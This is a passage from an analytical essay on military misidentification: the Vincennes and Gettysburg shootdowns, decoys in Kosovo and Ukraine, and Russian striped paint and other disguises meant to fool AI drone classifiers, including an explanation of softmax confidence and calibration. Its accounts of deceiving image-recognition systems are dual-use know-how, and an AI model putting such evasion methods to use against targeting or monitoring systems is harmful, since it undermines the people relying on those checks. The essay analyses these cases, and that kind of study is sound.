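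### Objections to the inquiry

Fogarty found no negligence and said Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. The two senior officers who reviewed his report disagreed about how much the false report of a dive had mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits Rogers's behaviour better. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because no electronic signals confirmed a fighter, so he had not yet made up his mind.

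A deeper problem with Crowe's defence of the decision is that if neither a civilian code nor an airway counts in an aircraft's favour, a low-flying airliner that misses the radio call has almost no way to show that it is harmless. Crowe argued that an attacker could send a civilian code or none, and might fly along an airway to confuse its target. Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes and routes before. Crowe wrote that Rogers could treat the aircraft as part of the gunboat attack "until proved otherwise". That presumption resembles the Navy's old one for defending aircraft carriers, and Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean.

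The formula that Schmitt and Schauss later proposed gives a rough idea of how sure Rogers should have been. Suppose that only lives count, that a successful attack would have killed 37 sailors, as on *Stark*, and that a mistake would kill 290 passengers. The chance that the aircraft was hostile would then have to exceed

290 ÷ (290 + 37) ≈ 0.89.

The threshold is higher still if the attack might have failed. It is lower if a captain is allowed to value his own crew's lives above those of strangers. Rogers did not know how many people were aboard, but he knew that the airfield served airliners.

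Others object that Fogarty, who ran the inquiry, was Central Command's director of policy and plans. He was investigating his own command's forces, and Crist had appointed him. He also had no access to the flight recorders or most of the wreckage. Crist censured the air-warfare officer in a private letter for failing to check the reports, but Crowe recommended withdrawing even that, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. But the inquiry did contradict Crowe's own first account. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his early statements that the plane was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty's findings about the data therefore deserve more trust than his findings about who was to blame.

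ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, writes that *Vincennes* was chasing the gunboats inside Iranian territorial waters. In warnings to the airliner, the crew said the ship was in international waters. If ADST is right, Crowe had less reason to hold Iran principally responsible for the deaths, though the ship's position would not change what the crew believed about the aircraft.

The psychological explanation is also less certain than its fame suggests. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and what people said in the control room had to be reconstructed largely from memory. Three others supported the coordinator's belief in a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had reached it independently. Several of the crew remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The airliner was falling through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, so some memories of a dive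 may date from after the shot. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator could have called out the shrinking range and that listeners mistook it for the height.

Before the Pentagon released the report, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that blamed the operators and cleared Aegis. Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed. But the design had made both of the crew's crucial mistakes easier, and he recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF set follow the selected aircraft.

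### Two missiles over the Red Sea

*Gettysburg* was the air-defence command ship for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group, which consists of the aircraft carrier and its escorts. In December 2024 the group was in the Red Sea, fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Navy released its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up, and continuing to do so, when they think a superior is making a mistake.

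The cruiser and the rest of the group had little practice working together. They had planned a ten-day training voyage but cut it to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning the first strike on Yemen, and many did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

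The Air Force Times timeline uses Greenwich time, three hours behind local time. The strike began at about 5 p.m. on 21 December. Between about 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. the group lost Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and tracks. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, so commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

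The group then spent hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones (Fabey, *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*). Late that evening, as the jets were returning to the carrier, several safeguards failed at about the same time. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. The radar aircraft overhead had a fault. The cruiser's IFF was not working properly, and the new watch taking over did not know this. People on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Two approaching F/A-18s appeared on its screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

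*Gettysburg* fired at both jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. Both survived. The second crew switched on their afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

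### The warnings nobody acted on

The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of faults. The display sometimes showed old replies, failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies, or did not connect a reply to the right track. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Crews did not report the faults properly up the chain of command, and the strike group did little about those it heard of.

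To judge what a missing reply means, a crew needs to know whether its IFF is faulty. The new watch on *Gettysburg* believed its IFF was working, but it was failing. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one enemy missile for every ten friendly jets and that a missile never replies. If the IFF works, one friendly jet in a hundred seems silent. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, and the odds of a missile rise from 1:10 to 10:1, or about 91 percent. If the IFF is failing and half the friendly jets seem silent, a missing reply is only twice as likely from a missile, and the odds rise only to 1:5, or about 17 percent.

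Link 16 could have compensated for the bad IFF by showing the jets' reported positions, but it was unreliable too. The false belief that all the jets had landed removed one more reason to doubt the identification. The F-15 pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 had reasoned similarly, from a plan under which no friendly aircraft should have been there.

Other evidence was still available. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report refers to "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly. Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* quotes a post attributed to the pilot of the lost jet, according to which the jet was at 17,000 feet and about 300 knots, descending to land. An anti-ship cruise missile normally flies much lower and faster. If the post is accurate and the cruiser's radar measured the jet correctly, checking its height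 and speed should have raised doubts that it was a missile.

At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, where the cruiser had reported a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the staff officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease or hold fire. Some people on other circuits called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored the calls or did not hear them.

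An order to stop firing would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it might have helped the second. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. An order also mattered for the rest of the five minutes, because the cruiser had fired twice in about a minute, had already targeted a third friendly jet, and had no order from the strike group to stop.

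### What counts as prudent

Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given "the totality of information available" to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Fogarty had called Rogers prudent, judging him by the information he actually used. Rogers would have done worse under the test applied to Hodges, because the airliner's true altitude was on a console beside him. Hodges, like Rogers, acted on a false picture that his team had failed to correct, so he would have done better under Fogarty's test.

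The circumstances explain part of the difference. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, while investigators found that people across the *Truman* group had enough information and time. Two cases are too few to tell whether the Navy had become stricter in 36 years or judged the loss of its own jet more harshly than the loss of a foreign airliner. The later test is better for preventing accidents because investigators who apply it have to ask why correct information never reached the person deciding.

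The Navy has not published any penalties. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that he was relieved, while The Washington Times reports that his normal two-year tour had ended. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of bad equipment and an unpractised crew. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet. They also said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives.

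### Would a machine have held fire?

The *Vincennes* case seems to support automation. A computer would not have misread a climb as a dive out of fear, or accepted a report because somebody shouted it. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data in the ship's command system, he "might not have engaged". Whether an automated system would have held fire depends on what it was programmed to attack.

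An autonomous weapon on the Vincennes would have held fire if its target profile required a military IFF code or a dive towards the ship, provided it used the main computer's data and ignored the separate IFF set. It would have shot down the airliner, even with perfect data, if the profile covered any aircraft that left an Iranian airfield, came within ten miles of the ship and ignored warnings. The crew's procedures came close to this second profile. An operator had labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast, and Crowe thought that Rogers would have had to treat it as a threat even if nobody had mentioned an F-14.

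The safer profile would be easier to deceive. A fighter that climbed along the airway with a civilian code would match the profile no better than an airliner, at least until it began to attack. A machine could watch for that change more steadily than a tired crew, but it would have less time to respond. Even with better sensors, whoever sets the profile would have to decide how much of this risk to accept.

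On *Gettysburg*, a machine with the same inputs would have started with the same two unknown tracks. It could have done better if it had monitored its own equipment and given a missing IFF reply less weight once the faults began. It would also have kept its record of the faults when the watch changed. But this assumes that the machine could recognise the faults, and although a dead receiver is easy to detect, an old reply on a display can look like a fresh one. The Navy found some of the faults in the Aegis software, so an automatic weapon built on that software could have had them too.

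A machine would also have needed a way to receive evidence that it was wrong. The clearest evidence came from a lawyer looking at a screen and from a voice on the radio, and a weapon that used only radar, IFF and Link 16 would have received neither. The people on *Gettysburg* and on the carrier's staff could receive such evidence, but it did not change their orders for almost five minutes. An automatic weapon could stop far sooner if its designers let any ship or aircraft in the group order it to hold fire. But the enemy would then have a reason to forge that signal, and a false signal during a real missile attack could leave the carrier undefended.

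## Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

The crews of the Patriot batteries, *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* misidentified aircraft without any enemy deceiving them. In Kosovo in 1999, and in Ukraine since the Russian invasion of 2022, soldiers have set out decoys to make the enemy misidentify targets. How well the decoys work is hard to measure, because the side that places a decoy likes to report that it drew fire, and the side that hits it likes to report destroying a real tank.

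### How many tanks NATO hit

From March to June 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. Pilots generally stayed above 10,000 feet, out of reach of most anti-aircraft fire. Serbian forces dispersed, hid their vehicles and put out decoys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) compares four counts of what the aircraft hit.

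| Who counted | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| General Pavkovic, Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Newsweek had obtained a draft by the team that NATO sent to examine the strike sites, and the magazine accused the US Air Force of suppressing the findings. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The team found 26 wrecks in the first category, and a British minister told Parliament that 14 were tanks and 12 were self-propelled guns (Hansard (2000)). Newsweek counted only the tanks, so the figures to compare are 26 and 93.

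*Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives NATO's breakdown of the 181 strikes pilots reported in this category. NATO confirmed 26 of them from wrecks and had other evidence, such as cockpit video or satellite pictures, for another 67. Nineteen were duplicate reports, nine were strikes on decoys, and NATO could not confirm the remaining 60.

NATO argued that the Serbs had towed the 67 missing vehicles away. The survey team did not start work until July, up to three months after the strikes, and armies routinely recover damaged equipment. According to *True Blue*, whose author had consulted for the Air Force on the campaign, the Serbs brought in about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks. *Disjointed War*, a RAND Corporation study, questions this account, noting that the Yugoslav army had few such transporters and little reason to risk them under air attack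 to save scrap. NATO had cited drag marks as evidence that tanks had been removed, but according to RAND the survey team found none.

Other evidence points to light losses. In The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, the reporter describes seeing only seven damaged or abandoned army vehicles on a 400-mile drive through heavily bombed areas. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show a decline of nine tanks over the year, from 1,025 to 1,016. NATO's team found 14 wrecked tanks, so the declarations cannot be a full record of losses either. General Pavkovic also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO planes, which was far from true.

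RAND's conclusion that the damage was "relatively modest" fits this evidence best, and it doesn't imply that anyone lied. NATO counted a strike as successful if an aircraft had dropped a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target and at least two sources supported the claim. A tank counted as hit might have survived with a broken track that its crew repaired the same day.

### The share that decoys explain

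Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) quotes a British headline of June 1999 about thousands of bombs dropped on "Dummy Roads, Bridges, and Soldiers". Decoys play a much smaller part in NATO's own figures. Of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, nine (5 percent) were known to have hit decoys. These nine were about a tenth of the 88 reports that NATO dropped from its count, and repeat reports were twice as common as decoy strikes. Across all types of vehicle, NATO identified 25 strikes on decoys.

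These are minimum figures, because assessors could count only the decoys they recognised. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would rise to 69 in 181, or 38 percent. That is very unlikely, since some of those bombs must have missed real vehicles or hit ones the Serbs later removed. The 67 strikes that NATO confirmed without a wreck may also include decoys, because a good decoy would have "appeared to be a valid target". It is fair to attribute at least 5 percent of the tank claims to decoys, but the evidence does not support blaming them for most of the gap between the claims and the wrecks.

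*Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) explains why pilots attacked targets they knew might be decoys. Haun flew A-10 attack jets over Kosovo and searched for targets with binoculars from above 10,000 feet. He could seldom tell a decoy from a vehicle at that height, so pilots usually attacked whatever looked like a target and concluded that it had been a decoy if it vanished. With plenty of bombs and few targets, he thought this was better than letting real tanks escape. He adds that the calculation changes when a force has only a limited stock of expensive guided weapons.

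### Dummy launchers and a mock F-16

Patriot batteries are Ukraine's only defence against Russia's advanced ballistic missiles, and Ukrainian units protect them partly with dummies. Two American air-defence officers describe the practice for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A team stays near the dummy battery, rearranges it from time to time and tends to it after a strike, as a real crew would. A Russian drone crew that keeps watching therefore sees soldiers working as well as equipment that looks real. Longer observation normally helps prevent mistakes, but here it can make the drone crew more confident that the dummy is real. In Kabul in 2021, the strike team mistook an innocent man's errands for hostile activity, whereas the soldiers around a dummy Patriot stage their activity to mislead whoever is watching.

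The officers recount an undated attack in which Russian analysts identified a launcher, a generator and a radar, and a group of drones hit the radar. Russian state media celebrated. The next day, a Patriot in the same area intercepted a ballistic missile. Russian bloggers rewatched the video and noticed, among other things, a man calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck.

Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Some of those claims must be false, unless "system" sometimes meant a single radar or launcher. The excess doesn't show how many decoys Russia hit, because misses, repeat claims and propaganda would also inflate the total. Real Patriots survive partly by moving. The two officers also want the US Army to equip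 its own batteries with decoys.

On 26 January 2026 a Russian attack drone hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 125 miles from the front. The Russian unit, Rubicon, published the video and called the aircraft a mock-up that Ukraine used to train technicians. SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that analysts had noticed that parts of the airframe had the wrong shape. One said it was a purpose-built decoy from a Ukrainian volunteer group. Ukraine also has real F-16s that cannot fly, which it uses for training and could use as decoys.

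The published accounts do not establish when Rubicon's operators realised the F-16 was a mock-up, so it is unclear whether it deceived anyone. If they found out from the final seconds of video, the mock-up drew a weapon that might have hit something real. If they knew before launch, they chose to use a drone on a training aid or a piece of scenery, perhaps for the footage.

### Decoy drones among the armed ones

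Russia also uses decoys in its attacks, launching unarmed drones alongside the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russian planners came up with the plan in late 2022, according to an unnamed source in the Associated Press's *Operation False Target*, and a factory in Tatarstan was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day by late 2024. The source and a Ukrainian electronics expert said decoys made up more than half of the drones then reaching Ukraine. British officials put the share for November 2024 at up to 60 percent (The Washington Times, 2024).

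The decoy share has since fallen, though the number of drones has grown. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put it at 40 percent in October 2025 (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that December, of which 3,065 were strike drones, which leaves 40 percent for other drones. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (Kyiv Dialogue, 2026) counts 5,059 launches in February 2026, about 37 percent of them in a group made up mostly of decoys. The latest published estimate is 30 to 40 percent for May 2026 (Militarnyi, *Russia Increases Intensity of Drone Launches Over Ukraine*, 2026). *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 Russian drones in November 2026 but does not separate out the decoys.

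These percentages look more exact than they are. Ukrainian crews say they cannot tell the two kinds apart in flight, so somebody must work out the split afterwards from wreckage, flight behaviour or estimates of Russian production. A drone that jamming sends into a distant field may never be counted.

The label "decoy" is also becoming a less reliable sign that these drones are unarmed. By late 2024 some carried up to five kilograms of explosive. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has described a new version of the Gerbera, the most common decoy, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. A defender who had learned to let Gerberas pass could now identify one correctly and still let a weapon through.

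### What decoys are for

The simplest purpose of a decoy is to use up the enemy's weapons. In an invented example, a city has 60 interceptors, each certain to destroy one drone. If 60 armed drones attack, none gets through. If 40 decoys join them and the defenders cannot tell them apart, the interceptors will destroy on average 36 armed drones and 24 decoys, and the other 24 armed drones will reach the city. According to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and an armed Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, so the 40 decoys would cost roughly as much as two armed drones. Ukraine's actual defenses also include jammers and gunfire, and the Associated Press found that fewer than 6 percent of drones hit a discernible target in the second half of 2024.

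Ukraine uses the same method. Two Ukrainian military sources told Euromaidan Press that decoys draw Russian fire so that armed drones can fly past while the defenders reload (*Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*).

Decoys also make defenders reveal their positions. Some Russian decoys carry a camera that locates air-defence positions and transmits them before the drone is lost, and others help pinpoint Ukrainian radars. This can work even when a crew doesn't believe the decoy is armed, because firing at it gives away the crew's position.

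The last purpose is to create doubt. The unnamed source said that the aim was to leave the defender in "complete uncertainty" about whether a drone was a deadly weapon or "a foam toy". Doubt also protects real equipment on the ground. A commander who knows that many Patriots are dummies has to keep hunting after each apparent success, and may hesitate to attack a real one. Russia varied the idea in March 2026 by fitting mock air-to-air missiles to Shaheds, which made real weapons look like more important targets than they were. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia uses decoy missiles on Shahed drones* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian defence adviser who expected every interceptor unit to chase such a target, whatever it took.

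### Why one sensor may catch what another misses

A radar measures an object's position and movement, a camera records its shape, a thermal sight detects its heat, and a radio receiver picks up its transmissions. A decoy needs to resemble the real thing only in what the enemy measures. Ukraine's air-defence radars show a drone as a point with a speed, a direction and a height, and a foam-filled decoy can match all three. A marksman who shoots drones down told the Associated Press that he could not tell decoys from armed drones by eye either, because the difference is inside.

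Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones that send back low-resolution video, and the two officers think a moderately convincing dummy Patriot is good enough to fool them. A sharper camera or a closer pass might expose it. A dummy radar never transmits, but Ukrainian crews also keep their real radars silent as much as they can, so radio silence is weak evidence of a dummy, just as a missing IFF reply was weak evidence.

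Requiring two sensors to agree helps if their errors are independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dummy passes a camera test 80 percent of the time and a heat test 30 percent of the time, so it passes both 24 percent of the time. A real launcher that passes them 95 and 90 percent of the time would pass both about 86 percent of the time. Adding the heat test would prevent most attacks on dummies, but the attacker would miss about 14 percent of real launchers, up from 5 percent with the camera alone.

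### When the strike seems to confirm itself

The video of a strike usually comes from the same kind of camera that was used to misidentify the target. A decoy that looked real before impact also looks real in the recording, and flame and smoke may appear whether the target was real or fake. Video can therefore show that a pilot hit what he aimed at, but it is much weaker evidence of what that object was. NATO's assessors nevertheless accepted cockpit video as a second source for a pilot's claim, and 55 percent of their validated strikes had only one source besides the pilot's report.

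Haun's worst mistake involved no decoy, but he misread its result in the same way. On 12 May 1999 he found a long metal barn near the village of Viti. There were empty earth banks of the kind that protect tanks, heavy vehicle tracks in the mud led to the barn, and intelligence had placed tanks in the village. He got permission to attack, and the barn burned with a pale yellowish-green smoke. Pilots from his squadron had reported the same smoke the day before, after attacking a building where a surveillance drone had seen 20 military vehicles. Haun counted the strike as a success until he visited in 2010, when the farmer's family told him that troops had kept tanks in the barn but moved them out the day before the strike. He had burned a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. The farmer and his wife, who were in the house attached to the barn, ran into the woods and survived.

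A recording can also expose a mistake, as it did with the tow truck, if people with time and no stake in the result study it, but by then the attacker has usually wasted a weapon on the decoy.

### What an independent count would need

Haun visited six sites, all chosen partly because they were near main roads, but the Serbs had put many of their decoys elsewhere. He admits that this biases his sample. A fair survey would list every reported strike first and then visit a random selection. Investigators would need to arrive within hours or days, before anyone moved the wrecks, and examine them closely enough to tell a tank from an imitation. They would also need the defender's records of where it placed decoys and which real vehicles it lost. Neither army in Ukraine is likely to hand these over during the war.

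Assessors would need other sources as well as better pictures. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes an American exercise in Korea in 2002 in which analysts relied almost entirely on imagery, although the simulation could supply reports from more than 50 other sources. An assessor who works that way will tend to repeat any mistake that began with an image.

Even simple totals are unreliable when each side counts for itself. Russia's defence ministry said it had destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, but it does not publish how many it failed to stop. Owl Insight's figures for the same month show at least 159 Russian missiles launched and at least 194 shot down by Ukraine, so at least one of those numbers is wrong or incomplete.

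Even a full count of decoys hit would not measure their success. A decoy succeeds if it saves a real target, so an investigator would have to estimate where the weapon would otherwise have gone. Haun makes the related point that aircraft can have an effect while destroying few tanks, if the threat of air attack keeps the tanks hidden.

### When nobody looks before impact

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator. The American officers cite weapons with automatic recognition as one reason to field large numbers of merely adequate decoys.

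Having a person look at the target before impact is not a reliable safeguard against decoys. People examined the dummy Patriot and approved the attack, and experienced pilots bombed decoys in Kosovo. A machine might do better if it combined several sensors and had no bias toward reporting a kill. However, people may notice something that nobody thought to put in the target profile, such as a crew that seems unworried, and may grow suspicious after being fooled once.

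Copies of the same software are also likely to fail together. If a dummy has a 60 percent chance of fooling any one observer, the chance that it fools ten independent observers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. For ten drones that run the same program and view the dummy from much the same angle, the chance is close to 60 percent. People who share training and expectations are not fully independent either, but they can warn one another. If a drone destroys itself on impact without sending back pictures that somebody checks, the error may go unnoticed. Its owner may record ten hits on a Patriot and plan the next attack as if the battery were gone.

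An attacker can accept such waste if the weapons are cheap, as Haun's squadron did with its bombs. But a weapon that fires at everything resembling a launcher will also fire at a civilian lorry that resembles one. Ukraine's defenders can shoot at every suspicious blip because a mistake normally wastes only an interceptor. On a road or in a village, firing that readily could kill people. If no person checks the target, the only protection is the evidence the designers required before the weapon could attack.

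## Paint and disguise against image recognition

A dummy launcher draws fire because it looks real. In late May 2026 Russian crews began painting real supply trucks, apparently to stop the software in Ukrainian drones from recognising them.

### The striped trucks

Khomenko notes in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that on 30 May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a KamAZ military truck painted black and white. More photographs followed on social media within days. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two patterns on KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks, fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres.

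A Russian military blogger said the zebra paint on Russian trucks was meant to confuse the Hornet, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. The Hornet is an American-made polystyrene attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Ukrainian units were using modified Hornets to hunt trucks and fuel tankers far behind the front, on roads that civilians also used.

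Newspapers called the pattern "dazzle", after the paint scheme that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British warships in 1917. Its blocks of contrasting colour made it hard for a submarine crew to judge a ship's range and course. A Hornet depends less on estimating range and course, because it follows the object in its camera image until it hits. If the stripes help a truck, they probably do so by confusing image recognition.

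Two experts who spoke to RFE/RL expected the paint to have some effect. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said recognition software learns from labelled pictures to connect colours, patterns and textures with a label. RFE/RL added that forest green and the Russian "Z" would be obvious cues in this war. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushed the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resembled the training images. In an earlier case, Russian airmen laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

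Some Russian bloggers doubted the stripes would work. One channel wrote that they would help only if the truck drove in a herd of zebras, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026). The channel had shown the camouflage to three commercial AI systems, and all three recognised both the truck and the attempt to disguise it. This is weak evidence about whether the paint would fool a drone, which has to run its software on a small onboard computer and may see the truck from far away through a shaking camera.

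### How a classifier arrives at a label and a score

An image classifier starts from the brightness and colour of every pixel and puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. During training, a program adjusts the arithmetic until most of the labelled examples come out right. The last layer gives one raw score for each label that the designers chose, and the classifier picks the label with the highest. A standard formula, called softmax, then turns the raw scores into percentages:

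confidence in label *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) ÷ [exp(*z₁*) + exp(*z₂*) + … + exp(*zₖ*)],

where *z* is a raw score, *k* is the number of labels, and exp(*z*) means about 2.718 raised to the power *z*.

Suppose a classifier knows three labels, military truck, civilian lorry and tank, and a clear picture of an army truck gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The classifier raises e to the power of each score, so its confidence in "military truck" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 94 percent. Now suppose an unfamiliar object matches all three labels badly and gets −6, −9 and −10. The confidence is again 94 percent, because it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. The percentage measures how far the best label is ahead of the others, even though that label may fit very poorly.

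A classifier usually has to give every image one of its known labels, even when none fits, so *COMBOOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, adds a separate score for how unfamiliar the image is. *VOLTA* (2026) notes that neural networks often give high confidence to images unlike their training data, and describes an alternative called the energy score, which uses the combined size of the raw scores, information that softmax discards. In the example above, the combined size is about 4.1 for the army truck and −5.9 for the unfamiliar object, so a designer could tell them apart. Real cases are rarely so clear, and someone still has to choose the threshold for treating an image as too unfamiliar.

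A drone's software must also find objects before it can label them, and it normally ignores anything that scores below a set level. A striped truck may fall below that level and go unreported, as the painters intend. But a civilian lorry with an odd load or an unusual body is also unlike the images the software was trained on, and the software might label it a military truck with a high score. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that overconfident answers on such images can have harmful results. On a road with mixed traffic, such an answer could lead to an attack on a civilian driver.

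Engineers can correct the percentages by calibrating them, so that when the classifier reports 90 percent it is right nine times in ten. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines calibration with respect to a particular set of data, and the mixture in that set matters a great deal. Suppose that engineers calibrate a classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian lorries. A picture that scores 90 percent is then nine times as likely to show a military lorry as a civilian one. On a road with ten civilian lorries for each military one, the screen would still show 90 percent for the same picture, but the odds that the lorry is military would be 9 to 10, or a chance of about 47 percent.

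### What retraining costs each side

Humphreys thought the paint might work better than many people realised, but not for long. Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern "and the cycle starts again". RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might already be such a change. But Newdick had pictures of both patterns by 1 June, only two days after the Defense Express report, so the painters were more likely trying different patterns. They may have known little about how to fool the classifier. Russian forces have captured a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*.

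Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for defence technology, said Ukraine was "continuously adapting" but gave no specifics, so the costs can be compared only roughly. Russia pays for paint and labour on every truck each time it changes the pattern. Ukraine has to collect and label pictures, retrain the software, check that it has not become worse at recognising everything else, and load it onto the drones. Most of that work is done once per pattern, regardless of how many trucks are painted, and copying the new software to another drone costs almost nothing. Changing the pattern often therefore favours Russia, but the advantage shifts towards Ukraine as the number of trucks to repaint grows.

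The drones' own video supplies some of the pictures. Newdick adds that developers can train recognition software quickly in a digital environment. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) explores pictures edited by generative AI. If either method works well, Ukraine could prepare for patterns nobody has painted yet. Moore was more pessimistic, and thought programmers could put enormous effort into such a problem and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

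Retraining can also cause new mistakes. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. In the article reprinted by Modern Ghana, Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned that software trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Training the software to ignore paint is also risky, because civilian firms use KamAZ lorries too, and colour is one of the few visible differences between theirs and the army's. De Cubber made a similar point that a designer who trains software on military buses does not want it to generalise to school buses. An army that widens its target profile to include disguised lorries will therefore need some other evidence that a lorry is military.

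### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known story about fooling a recognition system is about people on foot. Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told it to the analyst Paul Scharre, who published it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. The system was part of Squad X, a programme to help infantry squads sense people approaching them. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field tests with Marines in California, but Root's story, as retold, has no date.

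For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot to train its system to recognise people. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to touch the robot without being detected. All eight Marines who tried succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

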